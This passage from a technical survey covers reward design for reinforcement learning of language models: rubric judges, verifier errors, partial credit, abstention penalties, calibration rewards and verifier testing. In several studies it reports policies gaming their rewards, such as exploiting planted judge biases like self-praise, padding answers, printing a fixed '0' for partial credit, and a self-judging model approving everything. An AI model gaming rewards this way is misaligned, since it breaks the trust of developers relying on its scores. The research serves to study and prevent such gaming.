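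r = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K) / (sum of the positive weights)

A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one earns 1. Some projects also give points for each fault the response avoids and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. For any single prompt, this only rescales and shifts the HealthBench score, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

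The instructions to the judge affect how strict a criterion is. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) reproduces the HealthBench instructions, which tell the judge to accept a criterion only if the response meets every part of it. However, the response doesn't have to include examples introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". If a criterion asks for side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", a response that mentions only cramps passes. A writer who wants to require all three has to list them without "such as".

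Splitting a verdict into criteria can make a weak judge more reliable. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this on instructions that a program can check exactly, such as length limits and forbidden words. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a judge's verdicts and scored it on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, Command R7B scored 84.2% when the judge checked a list of requirements and 80.8% when the judge gave one verdict on the whole response. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0%. On a sample of responses, the smaller judge had a J of 0.59 for individual requirements but only 0.14 for whole responses, where J measures how well a verifier separates right from wrong.

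### One answer under a vague and a precise criterion

Suppose the prompt asks how to stop a nosebleed, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Discusses first aid for a nosebleed | +5 |
| Tells the user to lean forward | +3 |
| Says after how long to see a doctor | +2 |
| Tells the user to tilt the head back | −4 |

"Discusses first aid for a nosebleed" is vague. A precise replacement would be "Tells the user to pinch the soft part of the nose for at least ten minutes". The policy writes two answers:

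```
Padded:  A nosebleed can be alarming, but the right first aid makes all
         the difference. Stay calm and lean forward. Dry air, colds and
         allergies are common causes. See a doctor if the bleeding lasts
         longer than 20 minutes.
```

Short:   Lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for ten minutes.
```

Under the vague criterion, the padded answer scores 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 out of 10, although it never explains how to stop the bleeding. The short answer scores 8. Under the precise criterion, the padded answer drops to 5 and the short one still scores 8. In a group with four answers of each kind, the padded answers have an advantage of +1 under the vague rubric and −1 under the precise one.

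The judge made no mistake with the vague criterion, because the padded answer does discuss first aid. A better judge would return the same verdict. Now keep the precise criterion but use a careless judge, which assumes that "the right first aid" includes pinching the nose:

| Answer | Vague criterion, any judge | Precise criterion, careless judge | Precise criterion, careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
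| Padded | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Short | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A model judge can give the same wrong reward whether it misreads a criterion or the criterion is vague. Using a better judge can fix the misreading, but only rewriting the rubric fixes a vague criterion.

A criterion can be precise without being narrow or literal. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that a rubric that takes the request "improve my Spanish" at face value rewards lists of beginner vocabulary. Its rubric writers therefore read several responses and restate what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria. They also stop splitting criteria at the smallest unit that still means something. However, Dash and colleagues advise against combining requirements in a single question. When a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris, for example, a response may meet the requirement for the topic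 or the number of points but not both.

### Judges that give credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's mistakes build up during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies regraded the responses with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical verdicts and 76% of the science verdicts, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

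Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit since the last check. They calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise under the weak judge.

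A rising share of rejected credit doesn't prove that the policy got worse, because the share could also rise when the policy runs out of real improvements. HealthBench scores are better evidence, since neither the training judges nor the panel produced them. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%.

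A language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge had credited a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it had treated something absent or implied as stated, like the careless judge in the nosebleed example. In the remaining 29%, it had accepted related content in place of the specific claim the criterion required. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions. This suggests that splitting compound criteria would help with either judge, though the team didn't test it.

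Some judges approve responses with no real content, and this weakness caused some of the collapses described earlier. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found it in many models, including leading commercial ones, even when the judge had a reference answer to compare with the response.

A policy that judges its own responses can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. When Dash and colleagues let Command R7B judge its own responses without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They attribute the drop to the model approving almost everything. In 100-step runs, extra training on labelled verdicts and a penalty for over-approval brought the score to 77.0%, well below the score reached with a separate judge.

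### How long a policy takes to find a bias

Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to see when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases one at a time. One judge graded each response against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 points whenever it found a chosen feature. The features were specific words, a particular format, blessing phrases and praise of the response itself. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each planted bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

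In six of the eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bias. The team dated the start of exploitation to the step at which two conditions held: the bonus had clearly inflated the average reward, and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. To explain the differences in timing, they calculated an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps. It divides the odds that a successful response contains the feature by the same odds for an unsuccessful one, so a value above 1 means that the feature tends to accompany success:

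| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On each task, the policy was slower to exploit features that tended to accompany failure. This fits the finding in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that training on correct answers also makes the habits that accompany them more common. But there were only six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common the feature was at the start. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature's initial rarity explains the two runs without exploitation, which rewarded blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the special format on HealthBench.

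Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly. The format spread much more slowly, probably because it was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked for the format directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 barely affected how fast the format spread.

Self-praise took longest to appear on both tasks and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 47.4% after training without a planted bias and 36.1% after training with the self-praise bonus, below the untrained model's 42.8%. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, the VerInstruct policies scored 33.3% without the planted bias and 23.7% with the self-praise bonus. A short trial run would have missed self-praise, since only two of the six exploits began within 100 steps.

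*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also found that exploitation can start late or not at all. With a judge built to accept every answer outside a box, exploitation began at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A policy not primed to exploit the flaw produced only five responses in 76,800 that could have exploited it, and never learned to do so.

### When a cheap judge is good enough

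Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about weak judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. Plesner had also led the earlier study in which inverted test results did little harm. The new study compared 12 judges for training Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench and on financial and legal questions from PRBench, a similar collection. Three expensive frontier models then scored the trained policies and provided the standard for assessing the judges' verdicts.

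These are some of the HealthBench results for the 8-billion-parameter policy, which scored 0.33 before training. *F1* combines a judge's precision and recall in one number, with 1 meaning perfect agreement with the frontier models:

| Training judge | F1 | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
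| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |

Grading 1,000 responses costs about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model. Across all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma as the judge scored on average only 0.01 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. This gap is somewhat understated because the team chose Gemma after seeing the results. The study also had no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

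A judge's agreement with the frontier models poorly predicted its value in training. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B have the same F1, but training with one produced nearly the best policy and training with the other ruined the policy, for reasons the team couldn't determine. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, two judges agreed equally well with human experts, but the policies trained with them reached 48.9% and 56.6% on HealthBench. F1 counts all errors equally, but an error's effect on training depends on whether it changes the ranking of responses to the same prompt and whether the policy can learn to cause it.

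Mahmoud and colleagues probably found so much more harm because they trained for longer. Plesner and colleagues stopped after about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak and strong judges produced equally good policies at step 50. The gap between these policies on HealthBench was 1.2 points at step 100 and 3.9 points at step 450. A trial of 100 steps would have made GPT-4o-mini look good enough too, although steps aren't exactly comparable between the studies. The accuracy of the judges doesn't explain the difference in harm. Gemma 4 26B agreed with the frontier models on 78% of HealthBench verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with its panel on 83% of medical verdicts, although the two studies used different responses and rubrics.

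The choice of judge also matters. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, its reward rose while its scores from a stricter panel fell. It attributes the false reward partly to the judge giving credit for required content that was missing from the response. Plesner and colleagues got better results with the same data and a policy of the same family and size, so those factors can't explain the difference.

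The studies also differ in what they looked for. Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for reward hacking, although they noticed that responses to PRBench questions had grown from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit. They had frontier models score the policies with the same kind of rubric as the training judge, a comparison that can reveal when the judge misreads a rubric but not when the rubric itself rewards bad answers.

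### Rubrics that reward the wrong thing

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for bad rubrics by having the three panel models compare medical responses generated before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The responses also became nearly three times as long.

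One possible explanation is the distribution of weights. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require it to avoid errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The nosebleed rubric has the same weakness, because a response would lose no points for a false claim about the causes of nosebleeds. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with rebalanced rubrics, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

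The comparison without rubrics also used written criteria. The panel had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Someone who values completeness more might disagree with the panel's overall preference, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but the trained policies still scored lower than the untrained model on this measure.

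Weights can also favour the wrong criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential requirements.

To measure how much faulty rubrics matter, *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* damaged the HealthBench rubrics in several ways before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The table shows the policies' scores on 500 other HealthBench prompts, graded with intact rubrics:

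| Rubrics used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 23.4% |
| Original | 52.0% |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8% |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7% |
| Half of the criteria removed | 43.2% |
| High and low weights swapped | 8.4% |
| All signs reversed | 4.3% |

With half of the criteria missing, the policy still achieved about 69% of the original gain, presumably because responses that meet some criteria tend to meet others as well. Adding vague criteria did about as much harm as deleting half of the good ones. Reversing the signs taught the policy to do what the rubric was meant to prevent, but hardly affected its medical knowledge. It scored 61.2% on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, compared with 61.8% before training.

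Dash and colleagues varied the judge and the criteria separately, and they scored the results with an exact program. They used checklists written by the untrained policy, checklists written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and the true requirements stored with the training data. The table gives IFEval scores after 200 steps:

| Source of the criteria | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
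|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| True requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The untrained policy scored 73.9%, and training with the exact program as the verifier raised its score to 87.2%. The larger judge partly made up for the weakness of the policy's own checklists, adding 5.9 points over the smaller judge with those checklists but only 0.7 with the true requirements. Replacing the policy's checklists with the true requirements helped more, adding 10.8 points with the smaller judge and 5.6 with the larger one. Training with the smaller judge and the true requirements also produced a better policy than training with the larger judge and either set of generated checklists.

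## Grading partial success, uncertainty and length

Most of the checks described so far give a response all of the reward or none of it, although a rubric can give partial reward. Partial reward lets training distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, but it also lets the policy get some reward without succeeding, and sometimes that is the easiest way to raise its reward. The same problem arises when a designer rewards admitting ignorance or keeping an answer short.

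### Training that starts without any success

If every rollout in a group fails, an all-or-nothing reward gives the policy nothing to learn from. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a task where every rollout failed. The prompt describes a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, and the policy has to write out the path from the centre to a given end point.

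The experiments used four training algorithms. One was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Two others reward intermediate steps, and the fourth encourages varied responses. With each algorithm, the model learned a small version of the puzzle, with three branches of three nodes, which it already solved about 20% of the time before training. On the large version, the success rate stayed at zero with all four.

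The step rewards failed because they also depend on success. One algorithm has the policy finish the solution several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then rewards the step with the difference in success rates. If every attempt fails, the reward is zero. The other algorithm has a different model make these attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helper models that solved about 65% and 85% of the large puzzles, and at least half of the steps then earned a non-zero reward. The policy still never found a path, and its responses often broke down into repetition. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers solved the puzzle too differently from the policy.

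Changing half of the training puzzles to ones with five branches of five nodes let the policy learn to solve the large ones too, with Dr. GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward. Mixing in easier puzzles instead didn't help. With two-branch puzzles, the policy often explored only two branches of the large network, and with two-node paths, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. A mix of all these sizes also worked, so a designer doesn't have to know the right difficulty in advance.

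The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle. None of the four algorithms gave credit for a partly correct path, so the experiment doesn't show whether partial credit would have helped.

### Credit for unfinished work

In programming, the obvious form of partial credit is the share of tests a program passes. This lets GRPO compare the programs in a group even when none passes every test. But *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that the updates from such groups point in different directions and tend to cancel out. One program might pass six of ten tests because it handles short inputs, and another because it handles positive numbers. Making both more likely doesn't necessarily bring the policy closer to a program that handles all inputs.

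Partial credit for programs that only run without errors is easier to exploit. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for running without errors but giving a wrong output. The model often introduced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full solutions. Models trained this way solved fewer new problems than a comparison model trained without partial credit.

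Simple arithmetic shows when this trick pays. Suppose a serious attempt solves the problem with probability s, crashes with probability c, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong output. Its expected reward is

s + 0.2 (1 − s − c)

while printing "0" reliably earns 0.2. The serious attempt earns more only if s is greater than c/4. A policy whose attempts crash 40% of the time would therefore have to solve more than 10% of the problems.

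*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scale, intended to reduce the number of programs that crash or print nothing. A program scores 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Only the last 0.4 depends on the tests. If we ignore partly passed tests, a serious attempt earns more than printing "0" only if s is greater than c, so the policy that crashes 40% of the time would have to solve more than 40% of the problems.

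Partial credit is safer when it is hard to get without nearly succeeding. In the experiment with small search agents described earlier, credit for words shared with the reference answer barely changed the best exact-match rate. A policy's answer is unlikely to share words with a short reference answer unless it is at least partly right.

A designer can also grade a set of complete answers by how many are correct. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, asked Qwen3-8B for several different programs in one response and gave credit for each correct one. On MBPP, the first program was right 49% of the time, compared with 29% for a policy trained to write a single program. The single-program policy was a weak baseline, though, since even the untrained model reached 34% when asked for several programs. On medical diagnosis, the set reward raised the coverage of plausible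 diagnoses from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 50% to 42%. The reward does not depend on the order of the answers, so putting the best one first does not increase it.

### The incentive to guess

An all-or-nothing reward also treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A policy that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining becomes the better choice. With a penalty of λ, answering with confidence p earns p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only if

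p > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to benchmarks. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever a model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use such grading and give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for these benchmarks encourages confident falsehoods, or *hallucinations*, and propose that benchmarks penalise wrong answers and state the required confidence in the prompt. Their argument is theoretical, with no reinforcement learning experiment, but *TruthRL* (2025) reports the predicted effect in training. A right-or-wrong reward soon drove abstention to nearly zero, while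 a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong answers preserved it.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models in the prompt that a wrong answer carried a penalty of between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even with error rates above 10%.

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The last two columns apply two different penalties to the same results:

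| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average score if errors cost 1 | Average score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers but only one percentage point of right ones. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but about 25 points of right ones. The higher penalty is worthwhile only where errors are harmful enough to justify that loss.

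### When penalties teach a policy to refuse everything

High penalties can also make a policy abstain too often. On logic puzzles, a policy trained by Mohamadi and colleagues with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every problem. With λ = 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300.

*KARL* (2026) describes how an "abstention trap" begins. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Abstentions then earn the highest reward in the group, so the update makes them more common. If the policy starts to abstain every time before it has found any right answers, all rewards in a group are equal and learning stops.

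The trap can also silence a policy on questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain this with a simple model. Let a be the probability that the policy answers a question, v the log-odds of answering, and q the probability that its answer is right. Many trainers add a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, whose log-odds were v₀. The combined push on v is then

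a(1 − a) [q − λ(1 − q) − β(v − v₀)]

The bracket contains the average reward for answering and the pull back toward the starting model. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which approaches zero as the policy stops answering, so the pull that should prevent a collapse weakens as the collapse proceeds. If every question had its own v, the policy would still learn to answer the right ones. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so penalties on hard ones can make it refuse easy ones too.

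Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard factual questions on which answering everything lost points on average. On 500 new easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the policy was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control without the rewards from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates and recovered only after more than 6,000. The average reward is misleading during such a collapse because it rises toward zero as the policy stops losing points.

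This kind of collapse can happen only if answering everything would lose points, which a designer can check before training, but meeting that condition doesn't guarantee collapse. On competition mathematics with λ = 10, even the policy trained without penalties would have averaged −0.25, yet the policy trained with that penalty still answered about two thirds of the problems.

With GRPO, the size of the penalty can have no effect. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a right answer in its place would get +2.65. When answers are this rare, the policy learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the designer chose. Dr. GRPO, which Mohamadi and colleagues used on the logic puzzles, avoids this because it doesn't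 divide by the standard deviation.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a policy can always answer and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

R = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, between 0 and 1. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

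E[R] = p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c equals p, so an honest report earns the highest expected reward, p². When p is 0.3, an honest report earns 0.09. Claiming certainty earns −0.4, the same as guessing when wrong answers lose 1 point, and claiming zero confidence earns 0, the same as abstaining.

Because p² grows with p, the policy also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some rewards for honest confidence lack this incentive. Without the correctness term, an honest policy earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 at 30%. It could raise this to 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score common in forecasting causes the same problem, even with the correctness term. An honest answer at 30% then earns −0.31 on average, which is still less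 than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

The formula gives little reward for early progress on hard questions. Raising accuracy from 0 to 10% adds 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under a plain correctness reward. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the same improvement adds 0.11.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

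| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other data sets | Calibration error, six other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term reduced accuracy only slightly and almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task. On other data sets the error remained considerable, but training with the correctness reward alone had raised it above its level before training. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the confidence term lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

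A developer can still make such a policy abstain by withholding answers below a chosen confidence. The evidence conflicts on whether this works better than training with penalties. Che and colleagues used a confidence reward to raise the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, on the kind of training mix that had made the penalised policy refuse. But on competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues' penalised policies scored higher than a policy trained to state its confidence whenever the scoring penalised errors. The results may differ partly because Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal activations, while the policy in the mathematics comparison wrote it out.

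### Judges that prefer longer answers

Length usually enters a specification because a judge favours long responses. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, trained models to write step-by-step instructions for practical goals, such as making glazed nuts. A judge with 8 billion parameters checked whether the instructions contained any failure that would keep the reader from reaching the goal. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.5% of examples. A second term rewarded the right number of numbered steps, and a third rewarded a length close to that of the reference solution. The judge gave these scores after training:

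| Model | Length term | Instructions without a critical failure | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 43.5% | 98 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 54.4% | 130 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 48.6% | 97 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 67.0% | 149 |

The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.5%, so training without the length term seemed to improve the score almost three times as much as training with it, with instructions about 50% longer. Chang and colleagues call the runs without the term preliminary and attribute their large gains to the judge's preference for length. In early experiments, they had found that wordier versions of the same instructions could score higher even when the rewriting was not meant to add information.

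The size of the jump fits this explanation. Among the untrained model's instructions, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference was associated with 1.5% higher odds of passing, after controlling for topic, number of steps and required materials. At that rate, instructions 53 points longer would have 2.2 times the odds of passing, which would raise the score from 48.6% to about 68%, close to the observed 67.0%.

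Some of the improvement could be real, because longer instructions can include a missing time or temperature, and the judge is supposed to check for such details. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, confirmed a gain of 8 to 9 points for the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the length term. Chang and colleagues report no such check for the runs without the length term, so it is unknown how much of the additional 18 points a human reader would confirm.

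### Errors that length limits add

A length term introduces errors of its own because it penalises correct responses that need more space. Chang and colleagues use a term that gives 1 point for any length within 20% of the reference and falls off quickly beyond that. A response 1.5 times as long as the reference gets about 0.15 points from this term, even if it includes something useful that the reference left out.

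Hard length limits can do more damage. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues treated any response over 4,096 tokens as a format error, which carried half the penalty of a wrong answer. With λ = 10, a policy that needed 5,000 tokens to reach the right answer would lose 5 points, while one that answered "I don't know" would lose none. The rule encourages the policy to abstain on problems that need long reasoning, even when it could solve them.

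These are systematic false negatives triggered by length. A policy can avoid them by writing less, which is harmless if the extra text was padding. But if the problem needs long reasoning, the policy can't solve it without being penalized. The tight limit that Kirouane and Petrocheilos first set in their Greek experiment had this effect.

### When one part of a sum is easier to earn

Chang and colleagues added their three reward terms together, so well-formed instructions of the right length earned 2 of 3 points even if they were useless. As with format bonuses, the easy terms dominate the training signal while the policy rarely earns the hard one. With GRPO, they can also dominate once every response in a group earns the hard term, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up the remaining differences.

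Suppose all eight responses pass the judge and the format check. Seven are within the permitted length, and one is 25% longer than the reference. The seven earn 3 points each, and the long one earns 2.73. Under GRPO, the long response's advantage is −2.65, the same as if it alone had failed the judge. With Dr. GRPO, its advantage would be only −0.23, compared with −0.88 for a lone failure. Lowering the weight of the length term wouldn't help under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the change in this group.

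The sum nevertheless worked in *How2Everything*. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model passed the judge on more than a third of the instructions, and their average length was close to the reference. The main term therefore differed between responses from the start, and the length term mostly had to keep the length from changing. On a task that the policy almost never solves, the same sum would mainly train form and length. Adding the minor terms only for responses that pass the main check would prevent that, but a group in which no response passes would then receive no reward, as in the star-shaped network.

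## Testing the grader on fixed examples

After settling the format rule, the checks and the partial credit, a designer can find many of their faults before training. The designer runs the verifier on responses whose correct verdict is already clear and counts how often its verdict is wrong.

### Test cases with known verdicts

A designer begins by writing down what the verifier claims to handle, its *contract*. For the theatre problem, whose reference solution is 10800, the contract might say that the answer stands between answer tags, that it is a single number, and that commas, dollar signs and a final full stop make no difference. Without such a statement, nobody can tell whether a rejected answer in scientific notation reveals a bug or a rule that the policy is supposed to learn. A few cases then cover the main kinds of error:

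| Text between the tags | Purpose | Reward it should earn |
|---|---|---|
| 10800 | Reference solution | 1 |
| $10,800 | Correct rewrite | 1 |
| 10800. | Correct rewrite | 1 |
| 10801 | Near miss | 0 |
| 10080 | Near miss | 0 |
| 10800 or 10080 | Hedge | 0 |
| not 10800 | Negation | 0 |
| Nothing | Format without an answer | 0 |
| No tags and no text | Empty response | 0 |
| 1.08 × 10⁴ | Outside the contract | Record the result only |

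If these cases used hash marks instead of tags, XTuner's strict grader would misgrade both rewrites and the hedge. It would accept the hedge because its pattern takes the first number after the marks. The hedge and the negation come from a checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which warns that a grader that searches a longer text for the right answer can mark both as correct.

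Writing test cases by hand for thousands of problems would take too long. Software testers use *metamorphic testing* when they don't know the right output for an input but know how changing the input should affect the output. Applied to a verifier, the method rewrites a reference solution without changing its meaning. The verifier should still accept the answer, so any rejection is a false negative, and no person has to judge it. Adding 1 to the reference solution just as easily produces an answer that is certain to be wrong. A rewritten solution must still meet the question's requirements. For example, 12/36 equals 1/3 but is wrong if the problem asks for lowest terms.

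### Xin's audit of four verifiers

Xin applied this method to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. A program changed them in 43 ways. Some changes preserved the meaning, some made the answer wrong, and some, such as adding a unit, were acceptable only under certain contracts.

Two of the four verifiers were configurations of the Math-Verify library. One reads LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, and the other reads plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of work, which tidies both answers and compares them as text. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison with a tolerance, then symbolic algebra. Together they returned or failed to return 307,420 verdicts. These are the results for correct rewrites within each verifier's contract:

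| Verifier | Rewrites | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. Its only failures were crashes on text it couldn't parse, which included every set and every unreduced fraction. Xin counts crashes separately from rejections because the two need different fixes, and because a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer of some kind would otherwise appear to have no false positives for that kind. If the training code turns a crash into a reward of 0, however, it affects the policy in the same way as a rejection.

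Which verifier ranks first depends on which examples are counted. The audit didn't score the normaliser on 2,696 sets and unreduced fractions, which its contract doesn't cover. The normaliser rejected all of them, so counting them would lower its score from 95.2% to 87.0%, slightly below the cascade's. Leaving out the synthetic answers also puts the cascade ahead, by 88.3% to 87.8%. A designer whose policy often writes unreduced fractions should therefore include them in the test, even if the verifier's contract excludes them.

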